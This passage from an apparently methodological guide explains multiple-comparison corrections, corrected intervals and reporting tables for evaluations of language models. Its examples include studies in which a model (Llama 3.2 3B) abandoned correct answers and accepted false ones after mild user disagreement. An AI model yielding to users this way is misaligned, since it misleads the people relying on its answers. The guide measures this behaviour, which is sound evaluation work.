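| First prompt against second prompt | 0.0013 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| First prompt against no prompt | 0.027 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Second prompt against no prompt | 0.039 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.053 |

Only the difference between the two prompts is still significant. The last comparison has a product of 0.039, but it can't be counted as significant because a comparison with a smaller p-value was not significant.

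The multiplier can shrink without raising the chance of any false positive above 5%, because only a true null hypothesis can produce a false positive. Suppose *k* of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least *k* hypotheses are still in the list, so the multiplier is at least *k*. A false positive therefore requires the smallest p-value among the *k* true nulls to be below 0.05/*k*, and the chance of that is at most 5%, even if the tests are related.

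Shaffer's procedure also accounts for which null hypotheses can be true together. If the two prompts differ from each other, "no prompt" can't be equal to both of them, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. Both remaining multipliers therefore fall to 1, and all three comparisons are significant. This works when a researcher compares every condition with every other, but not when they compare each of several interventions only with the same baseline.

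Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for tests with fewer than 30 items and the Romano-Wolf procedure for larger ones. Romano-Wolf resamples the items to account for the correlation between comparisons that use the same items. If any condition has fewer than five items with the rarer outcome, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for all the comparisons. On simulated yes/no data, the choice of procedure made little difference. The chance of correctly identifying the best condition was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm, and 22.8% with either Shaffer or Romano-Wolf.

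Intervals need a correction too, and Arawjo recommends the Šidák method for them. With three comparisons, each interval has a confidence level of 98.3% instead of 95%, so that all three contain the true differences about 95% of the time. The interval for the first prompt widens from 3–32 points to roughly 0–35.

The version of the test can matter as much as the correction. The Holm-adjusted p-value for the first prompt is 0.053 with the exact McNemar test but 0.034 with the mid-p version, which is another reason to choose the test in advance. The researcher should also count every intervention tried, including any that seemed too unpromising to write up.

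#### Two intervals that excluded zero

Dutta and colleagues retested Llama 3.2 3B on 47 questions for which it had accepted a false answer after mild disagreement from a user. They asked the questions again after five unrelated exchanges. The model answered 33 correctly in their original wording and 37 in a new wording, a difference of −8.5 points. The 95% interval, from −17.0 to −2.1, excludes zero, but the Holm-corrected p-value is 0.5.

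The correction only partly explains the conflict. The published figures fit four items changing, all in favor of the new wording. The exact p-value for that result is 0.125, which is not significant even before the correction. Multiplying by the four tests in the family gives 0.5.

The interval excludes zero because Dutta and colleagues used a bootstrap. A resample shows no difference only if it contains none of the four changed items, which has a probability of (43/47)⁴⁷, or 1.5%. The interval cuts off 2.5% of resamples at each end, so its end nearest zero is a difference of one item, or 2.1 points. A Bonett-Price interval for the same result runs from −18 to 1 point and includes zero.

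In another comparison, Holm's correction changes the conclusion. On 46 questions where the same model had accepted a false answer, it gave 32 correct answers when the conversation began with its original correct answer, and 41 in a fresh conversation. The difference is −19.6 percentage points, with an interval from −34.8 to −6.5. The uncorrected p-value works out at 0.022, but because it was the second smallest of six, the correction multiplies it by five, giving 0.112.

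Dutta and colleagues correctly state that an interval excluding zero does not override the corrected test. Intervals with the same correction as the p-values would still be clearer.

### What to put in the table

Counts are more useful than percentages alone, especially when some answers are missing. Yang and Wang gave 20 impossible problems about steel beams to Gemini 4 Argon. It rejected three, accepted two and returned no answer to the other 15, mostly because it ran out of time. They counted the missing answers as failures to reject, which gave a rejection rate of 15%, and reported the number of missing answers separately. Excluding the missing answers would have given 60%.

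A reader also needs to know what the researcher decided in advance. Yang and Wang fixed a decision rule for comparing two answer formats before the first call in a follow-up experiment, and they report that the result did not meet it.

In the invented example, suppose one person graded all 120 answers by hand without knowing which condition each came from, so the grades needed no correction for a language model's grading mistakes. A full report could then fit in two tables. The intervals in the split table are Bonett-Price intervals in percentage points.

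| Split | Items | Corrected before | Corrected after | Gained | Lost | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | +40 | −9 to 76 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | +10 | −28 to 45 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | +30 | −9 to 59 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −33 to 33 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | +40 | −2 to 69 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −10 | −45 to 28 |
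| All | 60 | 21 (35%) | 32 (53%) | 16 | 5 | +18 | 3 to 32 |

All six split intervals include zero. They also all include the pooled estimate of 18 points, which is consistent with the earlier homogeneity test.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled effect | +18 points, from 35% to 53% |
| Spread of the six paired differences | Standard deviation 21 points, range −10 to +40; about 18 points expected from chance alone |
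| 95% interval for new items on these topics | 3 to 32 points (Bonett-Price) |
| 95% interval for the average over new topics | −4 to 41 points (t-interval, six splits) |
| Item-level test | Exact McNemar, two-sided, p = 0.027 |
| Split-level test | Exact Wilcoxon signed-rank, two-sided, p = 0.19 |
| Objections to true claims | 1 of 60 before, 2 of 60 after; 90% interval for the difference −4 to 8 points |
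| Interventions tested | One, chosen in advance |
| Answers per item | One in each condition, none missing |
| Grading | By hand, without knowledge of the condition; refusals counted as not corrected |
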